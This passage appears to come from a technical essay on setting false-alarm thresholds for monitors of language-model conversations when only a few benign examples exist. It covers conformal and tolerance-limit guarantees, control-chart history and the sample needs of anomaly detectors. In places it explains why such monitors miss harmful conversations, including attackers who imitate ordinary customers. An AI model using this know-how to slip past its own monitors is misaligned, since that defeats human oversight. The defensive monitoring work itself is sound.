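Tong and colleagues' simulation also used a standard normal distribution for the protected class, and gave the other class the same shape centered on 2. With these distributions, a threshold at exactly 1.645 would catch 64% of the other class, while thresholds at Hallee and Metzroth's three values would catch 38%, 45% and 49%. These percentages depend on how far apart the two classes are, but a firm that calibrates with the minimum number of examples should expect to miss cases it could have caught with twice as many.

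### What a given sample can promise

Most deployers face the question the other way round, because the sample size is already fixed. Setting (1 − α)^n equal to δ and solving for α gives the lowest rate that n examples can support:

α = 1 − δ^(1/n).

The table applies this at 95% confidence, with the highest score as the threshold and 2,000 benign conversations a day.

| Benign examples | Lowest rate that can be promised | False alarms a day at that rate | Average rate of the same threshold |
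|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 518 | 9.1% |
| 40 | 7.2% | 144 | 2.4% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 59 | 0.99% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 20 | 0.33% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 6 | 0.10% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 2 | 0.03% |

Beyond the first row, the lowest false-positive rate that can be promised is about 3 divided by the number of examples. So 40 examples can't support a promise of 1% at this confidence, whichever detector produces the scores. A vendor that promises 1% from 40 examples is either relying on other data or assuming something about the scores.

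The table shows the strictest promise each sample allows, but a looser one may be better. A firm with 1,000 examples that accepts a false-positive rate of up to 5% can set its threshold at the 39th-highest score, which gives an average rate of 3.9%. It will then catch far more abnormal behavior than it would with the threshold at the highest score.

The guarantee also applies only to a single draw of the calibration set. Suppose a firm dislikes the threshold from its first 59 conversations, so it reviews new sets of 59 until it has five thresholds and keeps the lowest. Each threshold had a 4.8% chance of being too low, but the lowest of the five has a 22% chance. If the firm had instead pooled all 295 conversations, it could have set the threshold at the ninth-highest score and kept the guarantee.

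### Risk control for language-model monitors

Schirmer and colleagues apply both guarantees to monitors that watch a language model's output as it appears. They use a framework called risk control. The user defines a loss, such as 1 for a false alarm and 0 otherwise, and the method picks a threshold that keeps the expected loss under a chosen limit. Rewritten for a score that rises with danger instead of safety, their rule for the average guarantee picks the lowest threshold that satisfies

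(f + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α,

where f is the number of calibration conversations the threshold would flag. The added 1 treats the next conversation as though the monitor were bound to flag it. With the firm's 40 examples and a 5% target, f can be at most 1, so the threshold is the second-highest score, just as the gap argument gave. If f is 0 the condition becomes n ≥ 1/α − 1, the first formula in the table. This rule is known as conformal risk control, and it also works for graded losses, such as the number of minutes a false alarm wastes, provided the loss is bounded and can only fall as the threshold rises.

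The high-confidence guarantee comes from computing an upper limit on the true false-alarm rate at each candidate threshold and choosing the lowest threshold whose upper limit stays within the target. The limit used, the Hoeffding–Bentkus bound, also handles graded losses. For a yes-or-no alarm, it gives the same minimum as the exact binomial count, 59 examples, when the threshold flags none of the calibration examples. When the threshold flags one, the bound requires 113 examples and the binomial count requires 93. A deployer that only counts false alarms can therefore review fewer examples by using the binomial formula.

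The first test of the two rules used mathematics. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Mistral 7B worked through a standard set of problems, solving 90% and 26% of them respectively, and a separate model trained to judge mathematical reasoning scored each step. A false alarm here means flagging a correct solution. Over ten runs, the average rule kept the false-alarm rate within the target on average, and the upper-bound rule kept it there with the promised confidence. As expected, the average rule flagged more of the wrong solutions than the upper-bound rule did.

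The comparison used two versions of E-valuator, a more elaborate monitor that trains a separate model for each step and accumulates evidence as the solution unfolds. One version flagged more wrong solutions at strict targets but exceeded its false-alarm limit for Mistral at 5% and 10%. The other detected about as much as the upper-bound rule. Both took longer to raise the alarm than the single threshold, which requires fitting only one number and raised it about halfway through a wrong solution.

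All the monitors also stayed within their false-alarm targets on two collections of harmful exchanges, but detection varied widely. On single-turn exchanges, scored by a small model fine-tuned for that data, the threshold rules caught nearly all the harmful ones. On conversations from an Anthropic red-teaming exercise, in which people try to provoke harmful replies, the scores came from the general-purpose classifier Llama Guard, and every monitor's detection rate was below 80%. In the mathematics test with Mistral, replacing the judging model with Mistral's confidence in its own words cut detection from over 90% to about 50% at a false-alarm target of 30%. Calibration can control the false-alarm rate even when the score is poor, but it doesn't make the score better at detecting harm.

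Schirmer and colleagues don't say how many calibration examples they used, so their experiments support the two rules without showing how the rules behave at 40 or 60 examples. They also use the method to limit missed detections, which requires harmful examples for calibration. By the same arithmetic, a promise to miss at most 5% needs 19 harmful examples to hold on average and 59 to hold with 95% confidence, but the firm has none.

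### A promise about the next hundred conversations

The guarantees so far concern the long-run false-positive rate. A manager is more likely to look at last week's alarms, and the false-positive rate over a short run of traffic can exceed 5% by chance even when the long-run rate is lower.

*Conformal Tradeoffs* (Zwart, 2026) gives a rule that covers both cases, called the small-sample Beta correction. For the long-run rate, the rule picks the lowest calibration score that, used as the threshold, gives at least the requested confidence under the Beta distribution. If no score qualifies, it returns "infeasible". The umbrella algorithm picks the same threshold using a different formula. For a fixed window of future items, the rule uses a Beta-binomial distribution instead, which accounts for random variation in the window as well as in the calibration sample.

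Zwart simulated a million calibration draws with a 10% limit on the false-positive rate, 90% confidence and a window of 100 items. With 100 calibration examples, the ordinary average rule used the 10th-highest score, and the false-positive rate in the window exceeded 10% in 41% of draws. The corrected rule used the 6th-highest score, and the rate exceeded 10% in 9.6% of draws.

The window noticeably changes the threshold in larger samples. With 200 examples, setting the threshold at the 15th-highest score is enough to keep the long-run rate under 10% with 90% confidence, but keeping the rate under 10% in the next 100 items with the same confidence requires the 13th-highest. The higher threshold allows for random variation within the window, which more calibration data can't remove. The effect on a daily count is small for a firm with 2,000 conversations a day.

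### Whether the bounds are too cautious

Hallee and Metzroth warn that the 59-run rule can lead to overly conservative results. In their normal-distribution figures, the limit overshot the true percentile by 41%. A deployer could reasonably object to losing so many detections because of a formula that doesn't account for how the monitor's scores are distributed.

Some bounds are needlessly cautious. Zwart's simulation included one based on the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz–Massart inequality, which limits the error of the entire distribution curve at once. With 100 examples, this bound required setting the threshold at the highest score, and it failed in only 0.04% of draws when the user had agreed to 10%. Tied scores also make a bound more cautious than necessary when the monitor flags only scores above the threshold, but breaking ties at random restores the exact figure.

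The binomial formula, by contrast, gives the exact chance of failure, v(k), for any continuous score distribution, however skewed or lumpy. With 59 examples, that chance is 4.8% when the user allows 5%, and the two differ only because the number of examples must be whole. The overshoot that Hallee and Metzroth measured comes from requiring 95% of calibration sets to give a false-positive rate under 5%. Because the rate varies so widely with 59 examples, meeting that requirement takes an average rate far below 5%, in this case 1.7%.

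A cleverer rule can't escape this without more information. Suppose that executors closing a dead relative's account made up 6% of benign conversations, a far larger share than assumed earlier, and that all of them scored higher than any other customer. About 8% of samples of 40 would contain no executors. A firm with such a sample would have exactly the same scores in front of it as a firm that never deals with executors, and any threshold within the range of those scores would flag the whole 6%. To be safe, it would have to place the threshold above the scores of people it had never seen, with nothing to tell it how far above. (It could satisfy the letter of a 5% promise by drawing lots and leaving the monitor switched off 61% of the time, which shows how little the letter is worth.)

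The larger the sample, the smaller the safety margin needed below the promised false-positive rate. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (Reehorst and Schniter, 2025) uses the Beta law to set a stricter threshold for detectors that spot unfamiliar images. It illustrates the method at a 5% limit and 90% confidence with 100, 1,000 and 10,000 examples. The formula gives average false-positive rates of 2.0%, 4.1% and 4.7% at these sizes, so a firm with 10,000 examples needs a threshold only slightly stricter than one that averages 5%.

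A firm with 40 examples can also accept less confidence. If it sets the threshold at its highest score, it can be 87% confident that the false-positive rate is at most 5%. That is reasonable for many monitors because, unlike someone certifying a reactor, the firm can correct a mistake after the fact. Too many false alarms will show up in the review queue within days, and the firm can then raise the threshold. But with only 40 examples, it can't promise a 5% limit at 95% confidence unless it assumes something about the scores it hasn't seen, such as that they follow a bell curve.

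## What is gained and risked by assuming the shape of the scores

If the firm assumes that benign scores follow a bell curve (a Gaussian, or normal, distribution), its 40 conversations are enough to promise a 5% limit at 95% confidence. The mean and standard deviation completely determine a bell curve. The firm can estimate both from ordinary scores, then calculate how often a score should land far above them, where it has no examples. All 40 scores help set the threshold, whereas the distribution-free method relied on the top one or two.

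Assuming the shape of the scores can save a lot of reviewing. *Applications of the Noncentral t–Distribution* (Scholz, 2008) describes a buyer who inspects a sample from each shipment. The buyer wants to accept at least 95% of shipments in which 1% of items are defective, and at most 10% of those in which 5% are defective. This takes a sample of 132 items if the buyer only counts defective ones, but 55 if the buyer measures each item and assumes that the measurements follow a bell curve.

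### Three standard deviations

The most familiar rule of this kind sets the threshold at the mean plus three standard deviations. If the scores are Gaussian and the firm knows the true mean and standard deviation, the rule flags 0.135% of benign conversations, or 2.7 a day. But the firm has to estimate both numbers, which raises the average false positive rate.

Let X̄ and S be the mean and standard deviation of n calibration scores, X a new benign score and σ the true standard deviation. The difference X − X̄ has variance σ²(1 + 1/n), because the new score and the sample mean both vary. Dividing by S in place of the unknown σ gives a quantity that follows Student's t distribution, which has heavier tails than the bell curve:

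(X − X̄) / (S√(1 + 1/n)) ~ t with n − 1 degrees of freedom.

The monitor raises a false alarm when a normal score X exceeds X̄ + 3S, which is the same as (X − X̄)/(S√(1 + 1/n)) exceeding 3/√(1 + 1/n). If the scores follow a normal distribution, the first expression has a t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. With ten examples the cutoff is 2.86, and the false alarm rate averages 0.94%. That is 19 false alarms a day, seven times the nominal number. With 40 examples the average rate falls to 0.26%, or about 5 a day. Errors in estimating the standard deviation don't cancel, because an estimate that is too small adds more false alarms than one that is too large by the same amount removes.

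As before, a single sample can give a much higher real rate than the average. One in 20 samples of ten examples gives a real rate above about 4.4%, and one in 20 samples of 40 gives a rate above about 0.9%.

Now suppose the scores follow an exponential distribution, which is highest at zero and has a long right tail. Its mean and standard deviation are equal, so the threshold is four times the mean, and the share of scores above it is e⁻⁴, or 1.8%. The firm would get 37 false alarms a day even if it had reviewed a million conversations.

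*On the Design of Control Charts with Guaranteed Conditional Performance* (Does, Goedhart and Woodall, 2020) distinguishes stochastic error from model error. Stochastic error comes from estimating the mean and standard deviation, and it shrinks as the sample grows. Model error comes from assuming the wrong shape for the scores, and more data does not reduce it as long as the firm keeps the same assumption.

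Model error also grows, relative to the target rate, further out in the tail. With exponential scores and unlimited data, a Gaussian threshold set for a 5% rate flags 7.1%, which many firms could accept. A threshold set for a 1% rate flags 3.6%, and the three-standard-deviation rule flags nearly 14 times its nominal share. Assuming the wrong shape can also make a monitor flag too few cases. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the mean plus three standard deviations is 1.37, so the monitor never raises an alarm.

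### What factories learned about estimated limits

Manufacturers have dealt with this problem since 1924, when Walter Shewhart proposed the control chart. Workers plot measurements from a production line and investigate any point more than three standard deviations from the mean. The nominal false-alarm rate is 0.27%, or one point in 370. The standard advice was to estimate the limits from 20 to 30 groups of five measurements.

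*On the Sample Size Problem for X and X Shewhart Control Charts* (Quesenberry, 1992) showed that 30 groups of five were too few. The false-alarm rate was 0.378%, which is 40% above nominal. Yet in simulations the average number of points before a false alarm rose from 370 to 403, which on its own would suggest that the charts had become more reliable.

Both figures can be right because charts with different limits have very different false-alarm rates. If one chart has a rate of 1% and another 0.1%, their average rate is 0.55%, twice the nominal rate. But they run for an average of 100 and 1,000 points before a false alarm, which gives a mean of 550. In Quesenberry's simulations, a few charts with very wide limits ran almost indefinitely and raised the average, while many others gave false alarms early. With only five groups of five, the average run was 1,347 points and the standard deviation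 was 9,173. A firm that judges a monitor by its average time between false alarms could be misled in the same way.

A chart of single measurements is the closest match to a list of conversation scores. For such charts, Quesenberry recommended at least 300 measurements and found that estimated limits behaved essentially like the true ones only at around 2,000. This advice considered only averages over many possible samples. Does and colleagues report that estimates of the number needed rose again once researchers considered how much charts vary from one user to the next. Charts that track the variability of a process often needed closer to several thousand measurements.

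Few factories can collect that many before they start monitoring, but they can instead widen the limits to allow for estimation error. Albers and Kallenberg (2000), in *Estimation in Shewhart control charts*, derived corrections for this and concluded that they reduced the recommended minimum from 300 observations to 40, with the charts still able to detect real changes. They later offered one version of the correction for the average guarantee, which concerns performance on average, and one for the high-confidence guarantee, which concerns a minimum performance with high probability. Does and colleagues consider the high-confidence version much more useful. *A Review of Measurement System Uncertainty Handoffs Across the Manufacturing Decision Lifecycle* (2026) recommends that anyone who claims a guarantee state the estimator, the sample size, the target and the probability level. This would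 also be a good rule for vendors of AI monitors.

### Normal tolerance factors

For single measurements, the high-probability correction is a tolerance limit, like Wilks's but with a bell curve assumed. The firm sets its threshold at X̄ + kS, where the factor k depends on the sample size, the limit α and the accepted chance of failure δ. Scholz derives it from the noncentral t distribution, a version of Student's t that is shifted to one side:

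k = (the 1 − δ quantile of the noncentral t) / √n,

with n − 1 degrees of freedom and a shift of z√n, where z is the number of standard deviations that a share α of a bell curve exceeds (1.64 for 5%).

| Benign examples | Average rate of 5% | At most 5%, with 95% confidence | At most 1%, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.34 | 4.20 | 5.74 |
| 10 | 1.92 | 2.91 | 3.98 |
| 20 | 1.77 | 2.40 | 3.30 |
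| 40 | 1.71 | 2.13 | 2.94 |
| 100 | 1.67 | 1.93 | 2.68 |
| Unlimited | 1.64 | 1.64 | 2.33 |

With 40 examples, the firm sets the threshold 2.13 standard deviations above the mean. If the scores are Gaussian, 95% of samples of this size will give an actual false-positive rate of 5% or less, and the average rate will be about 2.1%. Raising the threshold to 2.94 standard deviations above the mean lowers the 5% limit to 1% with the same 40 examples, whereas the distribution-free method needs 299 examples for a 1% limit.

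The formula works with as few as two examples, the minimum needed to compute a standard deviation. With only two, the factor for a 5% limit is 26, so the guarantee is valid but the monitor would hardly ever raise an alarm.

The Gaussian assumption also improves detection at sample sizes where both methods work. In the earlier simulation with two bell curves, the distribution-free threshold from 59 draws caught 38% of the abnormal class. The tolerance factor for 59 draws is 2.03, and a threshold set with it would catch about 49%. The distribution-free method needed 124 draws to do as well.

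Gaussian limits can extend well beyond the data. In an example from *Tolerance Intervals*, a chapter of the manual for the NCSS statistics package, the largest of 20 heights is 79. The software leaves the distribution-free upper bounds blank for 90% of the population and above, because 20 values are too few to set them at 95% confidence. The Gaussian method gives upper bounds of 82.3 for 95% of the population and 89.9 for 99%. Both are above every height in the sample, so they depend on the assumption that heights follow a bell curve.

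### A Neyman-Pearson classifier without the minimum

The umbrella algorithm needs 59 held-out examples for a 5% limit at 95% confidence. Tong, Xia and colleagues (2020), in *Neyman-Pearson classification*, point to a lung-cancer data set that has too few, since only 31 of its 181 patients have mesothelioma, the type whose misdiagnosis they want to limit. They therefore developed a parametric version of the algorithm, which assumes that each class follows a multidimensional bell curve and that the two curves differ only in their centers.

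In a monitor's terms, the method first trains a scoring rule that is a weighted sum of an item's features. Under the assumption, benign scores from such a rule are Gaussian. It then computes an upper limit on their mean from the held-out benign examples, using Student's t, and an upper limit on their standard deviation from the training examples of both classes. The threshold is

upper limit on the mean + z × upper limit on the standard deviation.

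The formula works for any small number of held-out examples, though fewer examples give a higher threshold.

The simulations used a 10% limit at 90% confidence, which requires 22 held-out examples under the umbrella algorithm. When the protected class had 20 examples, 10 of them held out, only the parametric versions could produce a threshold. As the samples grew, the umbrella algorithm caught up and often did better.

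In a test with 2,000 features and 300 examples of each class, the parametric method missed 82% of the unprotected class on average, while the umbrella algorithm missed 25% with the same kind of scoring rule. The parametric method never exceeded its error limit in 1,000 repetitions, although the user had allowed it to do so 10% of the time. It performed badly because its upper limit on the standard deviation becomes very loose when the rule uses many features. The shape assumption wasn't at fault, since the test data were exactly Gaussian.

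The firm can't use this method as it stands, because it has no harmful examples to train on. It doesn't need any if a vendor supplies the scoring rule, since the tolerance factors in the table require only benign scores. These factors would also have worked for the cancer data, provided the held-out patients' scores were Gaussian. Holding out 15 of the 31 patients would give a factor of 2.57 for a 5% limit at 95% confidence.

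### Scores piled up near 0 and 1

Anomaly scores are often not Gaussian. *The Threshold Paradox* (Cools, Stassin and Mahmoudi, 2026) found heavy tails in the scores that defect detectors gave to photographs of normal manufactured goods. Scores from safety classifiers can be even further from Gaussian, because many of these classifiers output a probability of harm, and a confident classifier gives most items a probability close to 0 or 1.

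To see what happens to a Gaussian threshold, suppose that a share p of benign conversations score 1 and all the others score 0. The mean is p and the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). A threshold at the mean plus k standard deviations is below 1 only if

p < 1/(1 + k²).

Suppose a monitor scores each conversation 0 or 1 and flags any score more than three standard deviations above the benign mean. If 3% of benign conversations score 1, the monitor flags all of that 3%, which is 22 times the nominal rate of 0.135%. If more than 10% score 1, the threshold is above 1 and the monitor can't flag anything, however dangerous. The false positive rate is close to 0.135% only if the share of benign conversations that score 1 happens to be close to 0.135%.

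The tolerance factor fails too. Suppose 12% of the firm's benign conversations score 1, perhaps because customers often mention passwords and stolen cards. (This is plausible, since ProtectAI v2 flagged 66.9% of benign tool outputs in one test.) With 40 examples and a factor of 2.13, the threshold is below 1 whenever seven or fewer of the 40 score 1. This happens in 90% of samples, and the real false-positive rate is then 12%. The firm would believe it had a 5% chance of exceeding its 5% limit, but the chance would be 90%.

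In this case, a distribution-free threshold set at the highest score would almost always be 1. It would meet the guarantee, but the monitor would flag nothing. The firm first needs scores that distinguish between the conversations now scored near 1. One option is to convert each probability s to log-odds, ln(s/(1 − s)), which turns 0.99 into 4.6 and 0.9999 into 9.2. This works only if the software stores enough decimal places.

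Converting the scores to log-odds still doesn't make them Gaussian, because scores that form two separate groups stay in two groups. For control charts, Does and colleagues report that transforming skewed data toward a bell curve generally doesn't solve the problem, because the limits lie so far out in the tails. Averaging isn't a dependable fix either, even though averages of many independent values tend toward a bell curve. Huberts and colleagues (2018) studied charts of averages and advised caution even with large samples. A monitor that averages its scores over the messages in a conversation has the same weakness.

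Another advantage of a distribution-free threshold is that rescaling the scores doesn't change which conversations it flags. The second-highest probability and the second-highest log-odds belong to the same conversation. A threshold set at the mean plus 2.13 standard deviations can flag different conversations on the two scales, so the firm would have to justify its choice of scale.

### Modeling only the tail

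A deployer can make a weaker assumption, which concerns only the highest scores. Extreme-value theory shows that for most common continuous distributions, the amounts by which scores exceed a high enough level u approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution:

P(a score exceeds u by more than y, given that it exceeds u) ≈ (1 + ξy/β)^(−1/ξ).

Here β sets the scale and ξ the shape. A positive ξ means a heavy tail, a negative one means that scores have a maximum, and as ξ approaches 0 the formula becomes the exponential e^(−y/β). The deployer picks u, fits β and ξ to the m scores above it, and solves for the threshold that a share α of all benign scores should exceed:

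τ = u + (β/ξ) × [(m/(nα))^ξ − 1].

*Setting the threshold for high throughput detectors* (Bridges, Jamieson and Reed, 2017) cites earlier work that applied extreme-value theory to streams of numerical data, where examples are plentiful. The top 10% of the firm's sample is four conversations, which is very few for estimating two parameters. The firm could lower u to include the top quarter, or ten conversations, but it would then be fitting ordinary scores as well as extreme ones.

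Even with ten, the estimate of ξ has a standard error of about 0.32 if the true value is 0. Suppose the firm wants a 0.1% false-positive rate, or two false alarms a day. If its estimate of ξ is one standard error too low, and β is off by the amount that typically accompanies such an error, the real rate is about 0.8%, or 16 false alarms a day. If the estimate is one standard error too high, the monitor raises about one false alarm every eight weeks and misses many attacks.

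With 1,000 examples, the top 10% contains 100 scores and the standard error falls to about 0.1. The method is more useful at that size, since a distribution-free guarantee of 0.1% at 95% confidence requires 2,995 examples.

Cools and colleagues dealt with heavy tails using a kernel density estimate, which replaces each observed score with a small bump and adds the bumps together. They set the threshold at the 97.5th percentile of the resulting curve. The curve follows the data closely where there are many scores, but beyond the highest score it is just the edge of the last few bumps, so its height there depends on the bump shape and width the user chose.

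### Checking the shape

A deployer can compare its scores with a Gaussian (a bell curve) by drawing a QQ plot, which plots the sorted scores against the values expected from a Gaussian sample of the same size. If the scores are Gaussian, the points fall roughly on a straight line. Scholz generated many such plots from truly Gaussian data, and some of those with 8 points were strongly curved. Larger samples curved less, but the points at the ends, which matter most for a threshold, still strayed from the line. Scholz warns against treating this as evidence that the data isn't Gaussian.

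Passing a formal test for normality is likewise much weaker evidence than failing one. Forty exponential scores are so lopsided that a standard test will nearly always reject a bell curve, and 40 scores piled at 0 and 1 are visibly not bell-shaped. NCSS ran six tests on its 20 heights and none rejected normality, but 20 heights contain almost no information about the tallest 1% of people.

Suppose 99% of benign conversations have Gaussian scores and the other 1% score far higher. Two-thirds of samples of 40 would include none of the high scorers, and a normality test could not distinguish those samples from Gaussian ones. The three-standard-deviation rule would then flag more than 1% of benign traffic instead of the 0.135% expected for Gaussian scores. Even when the whole distribution is Gaussian, a sample of 40 has only a 5% chance of including a score more than three standard deviations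 above the mean. The firm would need about 2,200 examples to expect three such scores.

Albers and Kallenberg (2009), in *Normal control charts with nonparametric safeguard*, suggest keeping the normal chart as long as the data indicate that its model error is acceptable. This works best for moderate targets, where a sample gives some information about the relevant part of the curve. For stricter targets, distribution-free charts need more data than users usually have, so *Exceedance probabilities for parametric control charts* proposes the compromise of fitting a broader family of distributions that includes shapes other than the bell curve. This reduces model error but adds parameters to estimate, which increases stochastic error.

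The firm can get better evidence about the tail once the monitor is running. Bridges and colleagues prove that if incoming data follow the fitted distribution, the expected number of alarms can't exceed the number the operator chose. A persistent excess therefore indicates that the distribution is wrong. In their demonstration, a detector that fitted a Gaussian to network traffic every 30 seconds did not hold the chosen alarm rate, which revealed the poor fit.

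If the scores were exponential, the three-standard-deviation rule would produce about 37 alarms on the firm's first day, when the firm expected about five. The firm could notice this without labeling the other 1,963 conversations. But a change in traffic or a real attack would also raise the count, so staff would have to read the flagged conversations to find the cause.

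## How many examples it takes to learn what normal looks like

The calculations so far covered where to put the threshold for a given scoring rule. A firm that wants a one-class detector fitted to its own traffic also has to learn the rule, so its 40 conversations have to show how ordinary conversations vary. The number of conversations it needs depends mainly on how many numbers the software uses to describe each one.

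### The smallest region that holds most normal behavior

A detector first turns each conversation into a list of d numbers, its features, which makes the conversation a point in a d-dimensional space. The features might be simple counts, such as the number of words and refunds, or the numbers that a language model computes internally. Statisticians describe the detector's goal as a minimum-volume set, which *Mass Volume Curves and Anomaly Ranking* (2017) defines as the smallest region that holds at least a chosen share of the population. For a 5% false-positive rate, the firm wants the region A that solves

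minimize volume(A), subject to P(a normal conversation falls in A) ≥ 95%.

The monitor flags anything outside A.

Many regions contain at least 95% of normal conversations, including the whole space, which would never raise an alarm. Choosing the smallest one makes up for the lack of harmful examples, because it would let the fewest harmful conversations through if they were equally likely to land anywhere. Real attacks aren't spread evenly, though, and an attacker who imitates an ordinary customer closely enough will produce a conversation inside the region, however well the firm has drawn it.

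### Distances and boundaries

The simplest scoring rule is the distance from a new conversation to its nearest neighbor in the reference data. This rule requires no assumptions about the shape of the normal region. *Learning Minimum Volume Sets and Anomaly Detectors from KNN Graphs* (2016) builds a score from nearest neighbors and proves that, as the sample grows, the regions defined by the score converge to the minimum-volume sets for every false-positive rate at once.

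A monitor's estimate of normal behavior can improve very slowly as it gets more examples. If normal conversations fill a d-dimensional region, the typical distance from a new conversation to the nearest of n examples shrinks roughly in proportion to n^(−1/d). Halving that distance takes four times as many examples in two dimensions and about a million times as many in 20.

The Mahalanobis distance needs far less data because it assumes that normal points form a single ellipsoidal cloud. It measures how far a point lies from the average, in units of how much normal points vary in that direction:

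D²(x) = (x − x̄)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − x̄).

Here x̄ is the average of the reference examples and S is their covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. A conversation 300 words longer than average gets a low score if lengths often differ by that much. S contains 210 separate quantities to estimate with 20 features and 8.4 million with 4,096.

A one-class support vector machine draws a flexible boundary around the reference examples. The user sets a parameter ν. Chen and colleagues, who use the method as a baseline, describe ν as an upper limit on the share of training examples outside the boundary and a lower limit on the share that are support vectors, the examples that determine where the boundary runs. With 40 examples and ν = 0.05, at most two fall outside and at least two are support vectors.

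ν limits errors only on the training examples, so it isn't the false-positive rate on new conversations. The user also chooses how tightly the boundary can curve. At the tightest setting, the machine draws a tiny bubble around each of the 40 training conversations. This leaves none of them outside, which satisfies ν = 0.05, but the machine then rejects nearly every new conversation, so its real false-positive rate is close to 100%.

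The number of support vectors is a better warning. Removing an example that isn't a support vector leaves the boundary unchanged, so the machine would have accepted that example even without training on it. Only support vectors can be rejected when left out of training. If 12 of the 40 examples are support vectors, the machine might reject up to 30% of the 40 when each is left out in turn. ν sets only a minimum on the number of support vectors, so it doesn't prevent there from being too many.

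### What dimension does to a covariance matrix

The Mahalanobis distance requires the inverse of S, which doesn't exist if the firm has too few examples. S is a sum of n terms, each built from one example's difference from the average. These differences add up to zero, so they span at most n − 1 directions. S has an inverse only if they span all d directions, so the firm needs at least d + 1 examples.

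Suppose the firm uses 4,096 features. Its 40 conversations vary in at most 39 directions, which leaves at least 4,057 in which they don't vary. Any departure in one of those directions, however small, would count as infinitely many standard deviations.

Having more examples than features isn't enough either. Take 50 examples with 20 features each. The total squared distance of the training examples from their own average is

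Σ (xᵢ − x̄)ᵀ S⁻¹ (xᵢ − x̄) = trace(S⁻¹ × (n − 1)S) = (n − 1)d.

The squared differences from the mean, written as matrices, add up to (n − 1)S, where S is the sample covariance matrix. The average squared Mahalanobis distance of the n examples from their mean is therefore d(n − 1)/n, where d is the number of dimensions. With 50 examples in 20 dimensions, that is 20 × 49/50 = 19.6. This holds for any data with an invertible S.

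New normal examples average 35.7. To derive this, assume that the features follow a multidimensional bell curve with true covariance V. The difference between a new point and the estimated average has covariance V(1 + 1/n), because both vary. The inverse of the estimated covariance is also too large on average:

average of S⁻¹ = V⁻¹ × (n − 1)/(n − d − 2).

Multiplying the two corrections by d gives

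d × (1 + 1/n) × (n − 1)/(n − d − 2) = 20 × 1.02 × 49/28 = 35.7.

The distances are inflated because 50 examples happen to vary too little in some directions. S therefore underestimates the variance in those directions, and inverting it produces large distances. The training examples' own distances are not inflated because S was fitted to them.

The table shows what happens if the firm sets its threshold at the distance that 5% of training examples exceed. It assumes 20 features that follow a bell curve.

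| Examples | Average squared distance, training | Average squared distance, new normal | New normal examples flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 19.5 | 44.4 | 82% |
| 50 | 19.6 | 35.7 | 67% |
| 100 | 19.8 | 25.6 | 29% |
| 200 | 19.9 | 22.5 | 14% |
| 1,000 | 20.0 | 20.4 | 6% |

With 40 examples, the firm would get about 1,640 false alarms a day instead of the 100 it planned for. With 50 examples, even a threshold set at the highest distance in the training examples would typically flag more than half of new normal conversations.

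With n training examples and d features, the ratio of the new average to the training average is (n + 1)/(n − d − 2). Keeping this ratio below 1.1 takes about 11 examples per feature plus another 32, or 252 examples for 20 features and about 45,000 for 4,096 features.

### Held-out calibration

If the firm fits x̄ and S on only one part of its sample, distances in the other part are inflated just as much as those of new conversations. The argument about gaps between sorted scores then applies for any number of features.

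To keep the false-positive rate at 5% on average, the firm needs 19 held-out conversations. It needs at least 21 others to fit a covariance matrix with 20 features. That adds up to exactly 40, so the firm can meet both minimums, but the monitor would be poor. With 21 examples, the estimated variation in some direction is nearly zero by chance, and the score depends mostly on that direction. The distances fluctuate so much that their average is infinite. Calibration would still keep the false-positive rate at 5% on average, but only by setting an enormous threshold, so the monitor would miss many harmful conversations.

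A common remedy is to add a small constant λ to every diagonal entry of S, which guarantees an inverse. In directions where the examples don't vary, λ replaces the missing variance, so the user's choice of λ determines the score there. Chen and colleagues tried several values in one of their detectors for Ministral 8B, a language model. With λ = 0.0001 the AUROC was 0.426, worse than chance, and with λ = 1 it was 0.890. They could tell which value was better because they had harmful examples to test against, which the firm doesn't have.

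### How quickly the region improves

No sample size is enough if normal behavior can take any form. *A Radon-Nikodým Perspective on Anomaly Detection* (2025) notes that anomaly detection is impossible without some restriction on the possible distributions. Mathematicians therefore assume that the density of normal points changes smoothly, so that each example also gives some information about the density nearby. The obvious method, analyzed in *Kernel Estimation of Density Level Sets*, estimates this density from the sample and treats the region where the estimate is high as normal.

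Ohn (2026), in *Coverage and shape of conformal highest-density sets*, separates two ways in which a learned region can be wrong. Ohn studies regions that depend on context. For a monitor, the context could be the customer's request, and the region would be the smallest set of agent behaviors that includes 95% of what normally follows such a request. The excess volume of a learned region over this ideal is

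(actual coverage − 95%)/t + excess mass,

where t is the density at the edge of the ideal region. The left-hand term is the cost of covering too much or too little. The excess mass comes from points on the wrong side of the edge, so it measures errors in the region's shape.

These errors shrink at different speeds as the sample grows. Write β for the smoothness of the density (roughly, how many derivatives it has), and let the context and the behavior have d₁ and d₂ dimensions. Ohn proves that, apart from logarithmic factors, the best achievable rates are

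coverage error: n^(−β/(2β + d₁)), and excess mass: n^(−2β/(2β + d₁ + d₂)).

Shape depends on d₂, the number of features that describe the behavior, but coverage doesn't. With β = 2 and two dimensions in total, halving the excess mass takes about 2.8 times as many examples. It takes 64 times as many with 20 dimensions and 67 million times as many with 100.

Ohn also gives a calibration method that reaches the faster rate for coverage even if the density estimate never becomes accurate. So a firm can get the right false-positive rate with a badly shaped region, but the bad shape will cause it to miss attacks.

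Having examples of harmful behavior as well as normal behavior makes the task much easier. *Rethinking the Unsupervised Paradigm in Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) compares the standard sample-size bounds for supervised classification and density estimation. The number of labeled examples needed for classification grows in proportion to the classifier's complexity, with no direct exponential dependence on the number of features, whereas the number needed to estimate an arbitrary density grows exponentially with the number of features. The paper's example of a hard case is WADI, a dataset with 122 channels of readings from a water-distribution system.

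### Looking for rare patterns

These rates apply to a detector that has to map the whole region, but many detectors look only for particular oddities. In *Finite Sample Complexity of Rare Pattern Anomaly Detection*, Siddiqui, Fern and colleagues analyze detectors that choose a set of patterns in advance and flag an item if it matches one that is rare in normal data. A pattern might be "the customer changes the email address and then asks for a refund". The paper's bounds on the number of examples needed depend on the complexity of the set of patterns.

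A simple case shows how this works. Suppose a monitor flags any conversation with a pattern that never occurs in its n reference examples. A pattern present in more than 5% of normal conversations has at most a 0.95^n chance of being absent from the sample. With H patterns, the chance that at least one such common pattern is absent is at most H × 0.95^n. To keep this below 5%, the firm needs

n ≥ log(H/0.05)/log(1/0.95).

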